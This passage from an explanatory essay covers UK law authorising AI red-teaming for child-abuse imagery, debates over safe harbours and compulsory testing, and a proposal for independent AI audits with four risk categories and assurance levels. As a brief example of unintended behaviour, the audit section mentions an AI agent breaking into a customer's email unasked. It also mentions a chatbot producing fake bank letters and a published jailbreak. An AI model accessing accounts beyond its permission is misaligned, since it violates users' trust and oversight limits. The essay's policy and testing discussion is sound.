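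The minister could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. The regulations could also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The Home Office left these details to regulations because the technology and the suitable testers will change. In the Lords, the government promised "rigorous oversight" of the testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

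The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, but its testing power did not come into force that day. Ministers must also make regulations, and Parliament must approve them, before a Secretary of State can authorise anyone to test. Until all of this has happened, a developer whose red team produces an illegal image can't rely on the new defence.

The defence may also matter to people who investigate other people's models. The Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that ministers could use the testing power to let suitable organisations possess such models, for example to learn what they can do.

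Authorising named testers in advance is stricter than a safe harbour for anyone who acts in good faith. The university researcher would probably gain nothing from such a scheme unless her institution obtained an authorisation. The strictness seems right for these images, because a test may create a new picture showing a real child's likeness, the picture could leak, and somebody has to look at it. Under a safe harbour, an offender could also pose as a researcher, and a court would have to work out his motives after he had made the images.

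The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but wanted testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. This is a fair criticism, because a developer that is allowed to test can still choose not to. Compulsory testing would mean more people handling illegal images, but a few authorised organisations could perhaps test on behalf of the rest.

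In CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, written during the Grok affair, a technology policy researcher argues that US law still does not adequately protect well-meaning testers from prosecution, and that this scares companies away from rigorous testing. She calls on Congress to create a safe harbour for responsible testing.

Some tests may avoid the legal problem. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes a technique for testing whether a model has a harmful capability without getting it to generate anything. This could be very useful for checking openly available models before a website hosts them. It can't replace every test that generates outputs, because a filter that inspects finished pictures can't be tested unless the model makes some.

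The AI Security Institute warns that testing before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that offenders run on their own computers.

### What an audit would add

Outside testers need access as well as legal protection. The AI Security Institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he acknowledged that a country that relies on someone else's technology can't be sure such arrangements will last, according to The Indian Express'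 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by independent experts who can see confidential information, including how a company trains its models, records of its decisions, and interviews with its staff. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
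- theft of models or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm

This covers more than most red-teaming does. The man who wants a chemical weapon falls under intentional misuse, and the agent that breaks into a customer's email without being asked falls under unintended behaviour. The eleven-year-old could fit under social effects.

For each risk, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Using all three matters when a company's policy is weak. An auditor who compared the letter-writing company only with its own policy would ask only about impersonation and miss threats, which the law and industry practice cover.

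Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches current best practice, as a starting point for the most capable models generally. They say the leading companies should soon reach the second level, at which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

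Each audit finding would also come with a list of the assumptions behind it, and would lapse if any of them stopped being true. For example, if an auditor approved the bank-letter filter assuming no jailbreak was public, her approval would end when somebody published one.

The proposal depends on having enough qualified auditors, which Brundage and colleagues admit is a problem. Companies might also pay their own auditors and look for lenient ones. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

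An audit could catch an error that even a very good red team would miss. Testers with access only to the chatbot can discover that it writes fake bank letters, but not that the first assessor left those letters out of her estimate. An auditor who could compare her assessment with the company's fraud complaints would see that £4 million was missing from her estimate.
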